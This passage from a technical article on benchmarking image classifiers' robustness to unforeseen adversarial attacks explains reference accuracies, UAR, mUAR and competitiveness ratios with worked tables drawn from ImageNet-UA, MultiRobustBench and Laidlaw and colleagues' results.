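Limiting the comparison to attacks unseen by both models changes both models' averages, and these changes partly or fully offset each other. On CIFAR-10, removing LPA raises the L2-trained model's average by 8.3 points, while removing the L2 attack raises the perceptually trained model's average by 5.1. On the ImageNet subset, the increases are 7.7 and 2.2 points, so the perceptually trained model's lead shrinks more. For the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, the two changes cancel and the gap stays at 28.9 points. That model averages 26.2% over the three attacks unseen by both models, and the perceptually trained model averages 55.1%.

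Jin and Rinard's defence trains on random perturbations rather than attacks, so its published average includes all five attacks and is 36.2%. A second perceptually trained model, which measures LPIPS distance with its own activations during training, has a higher published average, 45.6%, but that figure omits LPA. The model scores 2.1% against LPA, and Jin and Rinard's defence scores 9.1%. LPA therefore lowers only the published average of Jin and Rinard's defence, even though that defence withstands it better.

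If both averages omit LPA, the perceptually trained model leads by 45.6% to 42.9%. If both include it, that model leads by 36.9% to 36.2%. Most of the original 9.4-point lead therefore came from counting LPA for only one of the models. The perceptually trained model also has higher clean accuracy, at 82.4% compared with 72.1%.

### Checking whether a ranking holds up

A reader with the full table of accuracies can run most of the useful checks without attacking any model again.

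Models should be compared on the same types of attack at the same strengths. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which tests classifiers that can withhold a prediction, calls a fixed attack strength essential for fair comparison because robust accuracy is so sensitive to it. To compare two models, the reader can exclude every attack that either one trained on and average their accuracy on the rest.

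This works less well with many models. In the CIFAR-10 table of Laidlaw and colleagues, each of the five attacks was used to train at least one model, so no attack is unseen by all of them. Readers then have to compare models in pairs, using a different list of attacks for each pair. A benchmark can avoid this problem by withholding a fixed set of attacks from every defender, as ImageNet-UA does.

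**Leave out one attack at a time.** If removing a single attack changes the order, the ranking depends on whether that attack belongs in the list. In the 2023 ImageNet-UA results, DINOv2 has a UA2 of 27.7%, ahead of a vision transformer (ViT-base) trained against L∞ attacks, at 25.8%. Removing each attack in turn gives these averages, in per cent, with leads calculated before rounding:

| Attack left out | DINOv2 | ViT-base, L∞-trained | DINOv2's lead |
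|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 25.8 | 1.9 |
| JPEG | 29.6 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| Elastic | 25.6 | 25.7 | −0.1 |
| Wood | 26.0 | 22.8 | 3.3 |
| Glitch | 29.2 | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| Kaleidoscope | 25.1 | 28.3 | −3.3 |
| Pixel | 29.2 | 27.8 | 1.4 |
| Snow | 29.7 | 25.6 | 4.0 |
| Gabor | 27.4 | 26.7 | 0.7 |

Removing Kaleidoscope puts ViT-base ahead of DINOv2 on average accuracy, and so does removing Elastic, though only barely. Across all eight attacks, DINOv2's leads minus its deficits total 15.3 points, so removing any single attack on which it leads by more than that reverses the order. It leads by 38.1 points on Kaleidoscope and 16.3 on Elastic. Results on these eight attacks therefore don't establish which model is more robust.

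Perceptual training keeps its recalculated lead over L2 training on both datasets when any one attack is removed, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. Removing StAdv cuts the lead from 20.0 points to 1.6 on CIFAR-10 (48.1% against 46.5%) and from 9.4 to 3.1 on the ImageNet subset. The evidence that perceptual training helps against warps is strong, but the evidence that it helps against unseen attacks in general is much weaker. In the comparison with Jin and Rinard's defence, removing StAdv as well as LPA reverses the order, with their defence at 47.8% and the perceptually trained model at 45.4%.

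Removing one attack at a time can miss a problem when the list contains near-duplicates, because the remaining duplicate keeps the ranking unchanged. Also removing the whole family at once, such as all three Lp attacks in MultiRobustBench, is safer.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a "leave-one-attack-family-out" test of AdvGuard, a detector of prompts designed to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers withheld one of four attack families from training, tested the detector on that family, and repeated this for the other three. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average. This procedure leaves a family out of training rather than out of the average, so it doesn't test whether the average depends too much on one family. Here, though, the four results are so close (99.90% to 100%) that removing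 any one of them would barely change the average.

Testing each attack at several strengths shows whether one model leads at all of them or the two models' accuracy curves cross. Many papers report only one strength per attack, but *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Many earlier papers use only 8/255.

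Clean accuracy still affects an average taken over the whole curve. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that the area under a curve of robust accuracy against attack strength depends on where the curve starts, so it can't be used to compare models with different clean accuracies fairly.

The range of attack strengths tested also affects the results. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this in their study of how robustness transfers between attack types by dropping the weak versions of the L1, Elastic and JPEG attacks and the strong versions of the L∞ and L2 attacks. In the trimmed results, L1 looked stronger than L∞, L2 and JPEG, and training against other attacks seemed to give almost no protection from Elastic. Both impressions disappeared when they restored the full range. They recommend starting at a strength that barely reduces an adversarially trained model's accuracy and ending at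 one that either reduces it substantially or confuses people.

Some findings held across the range of attack strengths. One comparison paired models trained against L2 attacks at five strengths, from 300 to 4,800, with models trained against L∞ attacks at five strengths, from 1 to 16. The L2-trained models were slightly less accurate than the L∞-trained models against L∞ attacks and more accurate against all the other types.

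## Estimating how difficult each attack is

A low score against an attack counts against a model only if some other model could have scored higher. Researchers therefore need the reference accuracy, which Dai and colleagues define as the best robust accuracy that any permitted model can reach:

$$\text{acc}^*(A, \varepsilon) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{acc}(h, A, \varepsilon)$$

The attack's difficulty is 1 − acc*, the lowest error rate that any model in 𝓗, the class of permitted models, could achieve against it. Nobody can train and test every model in 𝓗, so researchers train a few against the attack and use their accuracy to estimate acc*.

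### Why an undefended model is a poor yardstick

Measuring how far each attack lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy would take less computation, but it would distinguish poorly between attacks, because most of them bring that accuracy close to zero whether or not a defence against them exists. On CIFAR-10, StAdv and LPA both reduce the accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' undefended model to 0.0%, so they look equally hard, even though models trained on StAdv withstand it far better than any model withstands LPA.

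An undefended model's accuracy can be a misleading measure of an attack's difficulty, even when it is above zero. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 at six strengths per attack. They publish the results as percentages of the reference accuracy, which convert to average accuracies of about 16.7% against Elastic and 1.1% against JPEG, a fifteenfold difference. The best adversarially trained models average 67.1% and 59.4% at the same strengths, so JPEG is only slightly harder than Elastic for a model with a suitable defence.

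### Adversarial Training Accuracy

Kang and colleagues call their estimate Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). For attack A at strength ε, it is the best robust accuracy among models trained against A:

$$\text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon) = \max_{\varepsilon'} \text{acc}(h_{A,\varepsilon'}, A, \varepsilon)$$

The model h with subscripts A and ε′ is one trained against attack A at strength ε′, which may differ from the test strength ε. The procedure has four steps:

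1. Choose one network for each dataset. Kang and colleagues use ResNet-50 for the 100-class subset of ImageNet and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10.
2. Train models at strengths that double each time. For Gabor, which adds striped noise, the series runs from 6.25 to 3,200, which makes ten strengths.
3. In each training batch, draw the attack's strength at random between 0 and ε′. This improves accuracy against small changes.
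4. Attack the trained models at each test strength and keep the highest accuracy.

Suppose models trained at strengths 1, 2 and 4 score 60%, 66% and 68% when tested at strength 2. ATA at strength 2 is then 68%, even though the model with that score was trained at strength 4.

The attacks take 10 gradient steps in training (30 for Elastic) and 200 in testing. Each attack pushes the image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Such targeted attacks are usually easier to withstand than attacks that succeed with any wrong answer, so these ATA values are suitable references only for models tested the same way.

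### Matching strengths to the L∞ attack

An attack tested mostly at low strengths will look easy. Kang and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing six strengths for each attack so that its ATA values follow roughly the same pattern as those of the L∞ attack.

They first set a range. The minimum is the largest strength at which a model trained on the attack stays within about 3 points of the 87% accuracy that ordinary training gives on clean images. The maximum is the smallest strength that either pushes the trained model below 25% or produces images that confuse people. (On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 40%, because there are fewer classes.) They then compute ATA at every doubling within the range and pick the six strengths that minimise

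$$\sum_{k=1}^{6} \left| \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k) - \text{ATA}(L_\infty, \varepsilon_k^{\infty}) \right|$$

where the second term is the ATA of the L∞ attack at its own k-th strength.

The table gives the resulting ATA values on the ImageNet subset, in per cent. The last column is the sum above, calculated from the published values. The Fog attack covers the image with a haze and optimises the haze's pattern.

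| Attack | 1 (weakest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (strongest) | Total difference from L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 59.1 | 19.9 | 36.9 |
| L1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 42.4 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 39.5 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 27.6 |
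| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 86.8 |
| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 52.1 |
| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 13.5 |

The attacks are well matched in difficulty at the three lowest strengths, where trained models' accuracy differs by at most 4 percentage points between any two attacks. The range grows to 10 points at the fourth strength, 33 at the fifth and almost 64 at the sixth, where accuracy runs from 1.1% against JPEG to 64.7% against Fog.

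Fog probably can't be made much harder without hiding the picture. Quadrupling its strength from 2,048 to 8,192 lowers ATA by less than 4 points. Since ATA never falls near 25%, the limit on fog's strength presumably came from the rule about confusing people. For JPEG, a single doubling of strength lowers ATA from 34.8% to 1.1%, skipping the 12.9% needed to match L∞, so a finer series of strengths would have helped.

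On CIFAR-10, the strongest versions of the attacks are more closely matched, with ATA between 17.3% and 35.4%, but that comparison covers only five attacks and leaves out Fog, Snow and Gabor.

Choosing strengths this way therefore removes only part of the difference in difficulty between attacks. The average ATA over an attack's six strengths is still 74.9% for Fog and 59.4% for JPEG, which is one reason to divide by ATA as well.

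### Three networks for each attack

In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues estimate a separate reference accuracy for each of the 20 strengths of every attack type instead of trying to match strengths.

The reference accuracy for each attack is the mean over three ResNet-18 networks trained directly on that attack. Training uses 20 search steps per image for most attack types and lasts 100 epochs, and the version of each network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy is kept. The reference accuracy for clean images comes from three more networks trained without attacks.

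A binary search reduces the number of attempts needed to test a network at all 20 strengths from 20 per image to about five. It finds the smallest strength at which the attack succeeds on each image. If an attack succeeds at the tenth strength, for example, the search next tries a weaker one. An image counts as correctly classified at every strength below the smallest successful one.

Averaging makes the reference less dependent on one lucky training run. But acc* is defined as a maximum, and the mean of three runs can't exceed the best of them. ATA is closer to the definition in this respect, and also in considering models trained at other strengths.

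### When the reference model is not the best defence

Any such estimate can be wrong in two directions:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{acc}^* = \underbrace{(\text{measured} - \text{true})}_{\text{weak attack}} - \underbrace{(\text{acc}^* - \text{true})}_{\text{weak reference model}}$$

"Measured" accuracy is the reference model's accuracy under the attack as run, and "true" accuracy is its accuracy under the best possible search. A poor reference model makes the attack look harder to withstand than it is, and a poor search makes it look easier. The two errors can partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

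Training on an attack is the obvious way to defend against it, yet it doesn't always give the best defence. The CIFAR-10 results of Laidlaw and colleagues include several counterexamples. Robust accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives the best result from any other model in their main comparison:

| Attack | Trained on it at test strength | Trained on it at double strength | Best other model |
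|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 49.0 | not tested | 52.5 |
| L2 | 47.8 | not tested | 43.4 |
| StAdv | 53.9 | 76.1 | 64.5 |
| ReColor | 65.0 | 81.2 | 71.0 |

For StAdv and ReColor, the best other models were trained on perceptual attacks and not on the attack in question. For L∞, the best other model was also trained on L∞ attacks, but with TRADES, a different training objective. Ordinary adversarial training ranks first only for L2.

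Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of changes helps a model withstand the same attack on new images. They tested this by doubling the training strength, which raised accuracy by 22 points against StAdv and 16 against ReColor. Perceptual training's advantage over training on the attack itself didn't carry over to the ImageNet subset, where the StAdv-trained model scores 65.3% against StAdv and the better perceptually trained model scores 51.3%.

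These results favour the ATA procedure. It trains models at a series of doubling strengths, which would normally include twice the test strength, so its StAdv reference would be about 76%. Training only at the test strength, as in MultiRobustBench, would give about 54%. Neither procedure would find a better defence trained on another type of attack or with another objective.

The estimate also depends on the network. Dai and colleagues chose ResNet-18 because it is quick to train, but nine of the 16 models they rank use larger networks. Seven use WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, and two use ResNet-50. The top three models by average score all use WRN-28-10, and the top two also had extra training data. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger networks can be more robust to the Lp attack used in training, so the ResNet-18 references are probably too low for Lp attacks.

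They present this as an advantage, since their scores can then reward a better architecture. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, where every entry needs to be compared with the same reference. However, the reference is the accuracy a small network achieved with standard data, which may be well below the best possible accuracy.

Kang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping their ResNet-50 reference accuracies when testing other networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on their ImageNet subset labels 86.7% of clean images correctly. A larger network trained on about a billion images reaches 97.1%, which is higher than every reference accuracy in their table. With a good enough defence, such a network could exceed the reference accuracies and score above 100%.

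A smaller error pushes the estimate up. Dai and colleagues choose the best epoch using the same test images that supply the reference accuracy, so that accuracy is probably slightly too high. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The bias is therefore probably a point or less, far smaller than the 22-point effect of training strength on StAdv. ATA has a similar bias, because it takes the best of several models on the test images. Choosing the epoch or model on a separate set of images would remove both biases.

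### When a weak search makes an attack look easy

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a standard test can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack.

Searches vary greatly in quality. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They gave every implementation the same maximum number of queries (forward or backward passes through the model). Limiting search steps instead would have been less fair, because some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings within a step.

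They then combined all the attacks into one ideal attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. An attack's "optimality" measures how close it comes to this ideal:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Each area is measured under a curve of robust accuracy against attack strength, ρ is clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the strength at which the ideal attack leaves no image correctly classified. For example, if clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 2, the box with sides ρ and ε₀ has an area of 1.8. If an attack's area is 0.9 and the ideal attack's area is 0.6, the attack's optimality is (1.8 − 0.9)/(1.8 − 0.6), or 75%.

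Only a few implementations came close to the ideal, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors. The same attack can perform very differently in two software libraries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the library AdvLib but 26% in ART. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A researcher who computed references with the ART version could seriously underestimate the attack's difficulty.

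More computation helps if it goes to the right attacks. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, repeatedly giving more queries to the attack that would improve optimality most per query. They designed the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, optimality matched or exceeded that of AutoAttack on all 13 models for L1 attacks, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. AutoAttack's optimality was at least 93.7% in every test, so a reference based on a well-run Lp attack probably contains little error of this kind.

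The same can't be assumed for warps or recolouring, because both benchmarks cover only Lp attacks. MultiRobustBench uses two of AutoAttack's methods for Lp attacks but a single 20-step search for StAdv and ReColor, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use 200 steps for those two. The MultiRobustBench references may therefore make StAdv and ReColor look easier, relative to Lp attacks, than they are.

When Kang and colleagues cut the number of steps in their searches from 200 to 50, the results changed only slightly, which suggests that adding more steps would make little difference. A different kind of search could still do much better, as AutoAttack did against DINOv2.

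An attack's strength can depend more on small design choices than on the number of steps. Perceptual PGD (PPGD), the other perceptual attack from Laidlaw and colleagues, must bring the image back within the LPIPS limit whenever a step exceeds it. It can do this by moving the image in a straight line towards the original, or by using Newton's method to search for a permitted image nearby. When AlexNet was used to measure the distance, switching from the straight-line method to Newton's method cut one model's accuracy from 45.2% to 28.7%. When the attacked model itself was used, the same switch raised accuracy from 43.3% to 49.7%. Neither method is always stronger, so the safest estimate counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under both.

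A weak attack makes accuracy look too high on both the reference model and the model being tested, so using the same attack on both removes some of the error from the ratio of their accuracies. The amount removed depends on whether the attack's search fails equally often on both models, which it may not.

### Matching attacks by how visible they are

Another way to put attacks on a common scale is to ask people how noticeable they are, as Laidlaw and colleagues did to set their small, medium and large limits. Participants saw one image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another image for one second. They called identical images different 4.1% of the time.

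The researchers also report how often each attack succeeds against a model trained on it, and subtracting that rate from 100% gives a rough reference accuracy. All figures are percentages:

| Attack | Noticed, medium | Reference accuracy, medium | Noticed, large | Reference accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 11 | 55.7 | 39 | 44.3 |
| L2 | 12 | 41.0 | 51 | 11.5 |
| JPEG | 16 | 74.8 | 51 | 56.0 |
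| StAdv | 17 | 65.3 | 37 | 44.6 |
| ReColor | 42 | 69.2 | 75 | 28.9 |
| PPGD | 9 | 31.4 | 25 | 8.2 |
| LPA | 27 | 1.6 | 45 | 0.0 |

People noticed the large L2 and JPEG attacks equally often, in 51% of pairs, but a model trained against the L2 attack kept only 11.5% accuracy under it, while one trained against the JPEG attack kept 56.0%. Attacks of the same nominal size are only roughly matched in visibility, since people noticed medium recolouring nearly four times as often as medium L∞ changes.

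Visibility is still a good basis for choosing attack strengths if the concern is an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Matching attacks by ATA doesn't work for this, because it may pair an invisible change with an obvious one. An evaluator can use both, first setting each attack's strength by visibility and then estimating its reference accuracy at that strength.

### The cost in trained models

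Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every batch needs its own attack. A 10-step PGD attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, and updating the model takes one more of each, so training uses roughly eleven times as much compute as usual.

Kang and colleagues report training 48 models on the ImageNet subset, an average of six for each of eight attacks. Applying their doubling rule to the ranges they give would require at least 57 models, so the 48 may not include every model used to choose the attack strengths. They trained on machines with eight GPUs each.

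MultiRobustBench needs far more models if each strength counts as a separate attack, as it does in the definition of acc*. Nine attack types at 20 strengths, with three networks each, require 540 models, plus the three trained without attacks. Each new attack type would add another 60. This is feasible because the networks and images are small. Laidlaw and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train a perceptual ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but about five days on four GPUs for the ImageNet subset, or about 40 times as much GPU time. Dai and colleagues cover only CIFAR-10 and say that even evaluating models on ImageNet would take a great deal of computation.

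Whoever builds the benchmark does most of this work. Others can use the published ATA values to score a new model by running six tests per attack, without doing any adversarial training themselves, as long as they use the same attacks and strengths.

Existing models can also provide a reference. Scionis and colleagues ran their attacks on 30 published models and recorded, for each image, the largest change that any of them could withstand. They call the resulting accuracy curve the "defense frontier". It needs no new training, but it can be higher than any one model could achieve, because it may use a different model for each image. For example, if one model withstands an attack on images 1 to 3 of a set of five, and another withstands it on images 3 to 5, each has 60% accuracy but the frontier is at 100%. The frontier also depends on which models are in the comparison. If none of them has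 a good defence against an attack, that attack will look harder to withstand than it is.

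## Dividing by difficulty: UAR and the competitiveness ratio

A robust accuracy of 20% is poor if the best defence reaches 80% against the same attack, but excellent if the best defence reaches only 22%. Dividing by the best defence's accuracy, used as the reference, and multiplying by 100 gives comparable scores of 25 and 91, where 100 means "as good as the reference". An evaluator can divide attack by attack, or add up the accuracies first and divide the totals. This choice determines how much each attack counts and whether the ranking can differ from the plain average's.

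### The formulas

Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), from the 2019 version of the ImageNet-UA paper, scores a model h against one attack type at six strengths. Kang and colleagues add up the six accuracies and divide by the sum of the six reference accuracies, which they estimate with ATA:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{acc}(h, A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

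In a plain-language account of the method, Kang and colleagues explain that a UAR near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence that knew the attack in advance. (In Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *advex-uar*, the code that accompanies the paper, the formula has no factor of 100, so a score of 0.5 there is a 50 here.)

The mean over several types is mUAR. The 2019 benchmark uses six, and leaves out L∞ and L2 because defenders so often train on them:

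$$\text{mUAR} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[\text{UAR}(L_1) + \text{UAR}(\text{Elastic}) + \text{UAR}(\text{JPEG}) + \text{UAR}(\text{Fog}) + \text{UAR}(\text{Snow}) + \text{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\right]$$

The competitiveness ratio (CR), from MultiRobustBench, treats every combination of type and strength as a separate attack. Dai and colleagues define a family of these ratios. Their leaderboard for average performance uses CR_ind-avg, which divides first and averages afterwards. With a set K of equally likely attacks,

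$$\text{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}}(h) = 100 \times \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{A \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(h, A)}{\text{acc}^*(A)}$$

An appendix adds CR_exp, which averages first and divides afterwards:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{exp}}(h) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{A \in K} \text{acc}(h, A)}{\sum_{A \in K} \text{acc}^*(A)}$$

Dai and colleagues point out that CR_exp is the same as UAR when K contains only one attack type. So computing CR_exp separately for each type and averaging the results gives mUAR.

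Dai and colleagues' standard for a good defence compares error rates, so none of these scores, which compare accuracies, quite matches it. By their standard, a model with 92% errors where the minimum is 90% does better than one with 20% errors where the minimum is 5%. The competitiveness ratio puts the second model slightly ahead, because its accuracy is 80/95 (84%) of the best possible, compared with 8/10 (80%) for the first.

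### All four scores on one table

Here is an invented example with two attack types at two strengths each. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Reference accuracy | Model R | Model S | R as share of reference | S as share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, weak | 80 | 60 | 64 | 75 | 80 |
| Warp, strong | 40 | 20 | 12 | 50 | 30 |
| Recolouring, weak | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Recolouring, strong | 10 | 8 | 4 | 80 | 40 |

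For model R, the calculations are:

- UAR is (60 + 20)/(80 + 40) = 66.7 for warps and (20 + 8)/(50 + 10) = 46.7 for recolouring.
- mUAR is the mean of those two, 56.7.
- CR_ind-avg is the mean of the four shares, (75 + 50 + 40 + 80)/4 = 61.3.
- CR_exp is the ratio of the totals, 108/180 = 60.0.

The same steps for model S give:

| Score | Model R | Model S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27.0 | 27.5 | S |
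| CR_exp | 60.0 | 61.1 | S |
| mUAR | 56.7 | 60.0 | S |
| CR_ind-avg | 61.3 | 52.5 | R |

Model S is better against the weak attacks and model R against the strong ones. R scores higher than S only on CR_ind-avg, where it leads by almost nine points.

### What a point of accuracy is worth

CR_ind-avg is still a weighted sum of accuracies, like the plain average. Its weights are proportional to 1/acc*:

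$$\text{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}}(h) = \sum_{A \in K} \frac{100}{|K|\,\text{acc}^*(A)} \times \text{acc}(h, A)$$

The harder the attack, the lower its reference accuracy and the larger its weight. The next table shows how much each score rises when a model gains one percentage point of accuracy against one attack:

| Attack | Plain average | CR_exp | mUAR | CR_ind-avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, weak | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
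| Warp, strong | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Recolouring, weak | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Recolouring, strong | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 2.50 |

Under CR_ind-avg, a point against strong recolouring is worth eight times as much as a point against weak warps, because their references are 10% and 80%. With the weights rescaled to sum to 1, strong recolouring gets 63%. It's odd to call this "removing" the effect of difficulty. In the plain average, a hard attack has little effect on the ranking because models can't differ much on it. CR_ind-avg scales up those small differences so that they can affect the ranking as much as the differences on an easy attack.

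CR_exp does nothing of the kind. Its denominator contains only reference accuracies, so it is the same number for every model:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{exp}}(h) = \frac{100}{\text{mean reference accuracy}} \times \text{avg}(h)$$

In the example, dividing the averages of 27.0% and 27.5% by the mean reference of 45% gives the 60.0 and 61.1 in the table. Dividing every average by the same positive number can't change their order, so CR_exp ranks models exactly as the plain average does, provided both use the same attacks with the same weights.

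Dividing by difficulty does change the level of the scores, which is somewhat useful. When a defence averages only 77.5% because one of four attacks reduces every model to guessing, it still scores 100 on CR_exp, mUAR and CR_ind-avg.

Correcting the level for difficulty would also help interpret results like those in *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. Their average accuracy over several Lp attack types was 12.3 percentage points lower than their accuracy against L∞ attacks alone. Some of that drop presumably reflects poor transfer from L∞ training, and some could arise because the added attacks, at the chosen strengths, are harder for any model. The raw difference in accuracy can't separate these two causes. Expressing each accuracy as a share of the reference before subtracting would come much closer to doing so.

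### Is mUAR still biased by hard attack types?

Dai and colleagues accept that UAR corrects for differences between the strengths of one attack. But they argue that mUAR can still be "biased by the difficulties of each attack type" because it gives each type's score equal weight, whereas their own ratios are weighted across types as well.

The formulas don't support this. mUAR divides each type by that type's own reference total before averaging. Suppose recolouring in the example became harder, so that every accuracy and every reference against it fell to a tenth of its value. UAR for recolouring, mUAR and CR_ind-avg would all stay the same. CR_exp, which is in the family of scores that Dai and colleagues propose, would rise from 60.0 to 65.7 for model R and from 61.1 to 63.0 for model S, putting R ahead of S.

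Both approaches also give each attack type equal weight. CR_ind-avg does so in MultiRobustBench because each of the nine types has 20 strengths. If a benchmark has one strength per type, mUAR and CR_ind-avg are the same formula.

UAR and CR_ind-avg differ mainly in how they weight strengths within an attack type. UAR adds up accuracies, so a point of accuracy counts equally at every strength, while in CR_ind-avg a point counts more at harder strengths. For the JPEG attack on the ImageNet subset, ATA falls from 85.0% at the weakest strength to 1.1% at the strongest. A point counts the same at both in mUAR, but if CR_ind-avg used these attacks and references, a point at the strongest would count 77 times as much.

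One version of the objection holds. Because UAR adds accuracies, the strengths with high reference accuracies dominate it, and they do so more for some attack types than others. If a model matched the reference at the four weakest strengths and got every image wrong at the two strongest, its UAR would be 90 for JPEG but 71 for Fog, where the reference accuracy stays high even at the top of the range. CR_ind-avg would be 67 in both cases. So mUAR is slightly uneven across types, because of how difficulty is spread over the six strengths rather than how difficult each type is as a whole.

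In practice, the type totals themselves have a small effect, and they give more weight to harder attacks, as intended. The six ATA values add up to 356.2 for JPEG, the hardest of the six types in mUAR, and 449.6 for Fog, the easiest. A point of accuracy against JPEG therefore counts 1.26 times as much as a point against Fog.

### A ranking that changes

The CIFAR-10 results of Laidlaw and colleagues contain a reversal between Jin and Rinard's defence and PAT-self, the perceptually trained model that measures LPIPS distance with its own activations. For L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor, the reference below is the accuracy of the model trained on that attack at the test strength. For LPA, it is 9.8%, the higher accuracy of the two perceptually trained models. The shares are not in the paper but were calculated by dividing its published accuracies. All figures are percentages.

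| Attack | Reference accuracy | PAT-self | Jin and Rinard | PAT-self as share of reference | Jin and Rinard as share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 49.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 75.1 |
| L2 | 47.8 | 34.9 | 43.4 | 73.0 | 90.8 |
| StAdv | 53.9 | 46.4 | 28.4 | 86.1 | 52.7 |
| ReColor | 65.0 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 109.2 | 97.1 |
| LPA | 9.8 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 92.9 |
| **Mean** | **45.1** | **36.9** | **36.2** | **70.3** | **81.7** |

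PAT-self leads narrowly on the plain average but trails by more than 11 points on CR_ind-avg, 70.3 to 81.7. With one strength per attack, the mUAR formula gives the same two values. CR_exp necessarily keeps the order of the plain average, with PAT-self ahead 81.9 to 80.2. PAT-self's share for ReColor can exceed 100, at 109.2, because training on an attack doesn't always produce the best defence against it.

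LPA alone causes the reversal. The two models' accuracies against it differ by 7.0 points, which shifts the gap between them by 1.4 points in the plain average and 14.3 points in CR_ind-avg. Over the other four attacks, PAT-self has the higher plain average, and it also leads after normalising, by 82.5 to 78.9.

An error in the LPA reference is unlikely to explain the result, because the reference would have to be about 49%, five times the best accuracy in the table, for PAT-self to rank first again. Unfamiliarity with LPA doesn't explain it either, since PAT-self was trained with a faster version of the same attack.

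Which ranking is better depends on the question. PAT-self is the better choice for someone who expects these five attacks in equal numbers, because it will label slightly more images correctly. If the question is how much of the achievable robustness each method delivers, there is a reason to prefer Jin and Rinard's method, which comes close to the best known result against LPA, an attack that defeats nearly every other defence. That reason is weak, though, because both models fail on more than 90% of images under LPA, and the whole normalised lead comes from seven images in every hundred.

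Reversals like this also seem to be rare. Laidlaw and colleagues compare 12 models on CIFAR-10, and among the 66 possible pairs, the same calculation reverses no others. On the ImageNet subset, with nine models and six attacks, it reverses none of the 36 pairs. The references there are again the accuracies of models trained on each attack, with 2.4% for LPA. The order changes only when two models are nearly tied on the plain average and far apart, relative to the reference, on a hard attack. Few pairs meet both conditions, since only three of the 12 CIFAR-10 models score above 1.1% against LPA.

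### What mUAR showed about adversarial training

Kang and colleagues used mUAR to test whether training harder against one attack makes a model more robust in general. The table below gives their results for ResNet-50 models on the ImageNet subset, with clean accuracy in per cent and the other columns as scores out of 100.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
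| No attack | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

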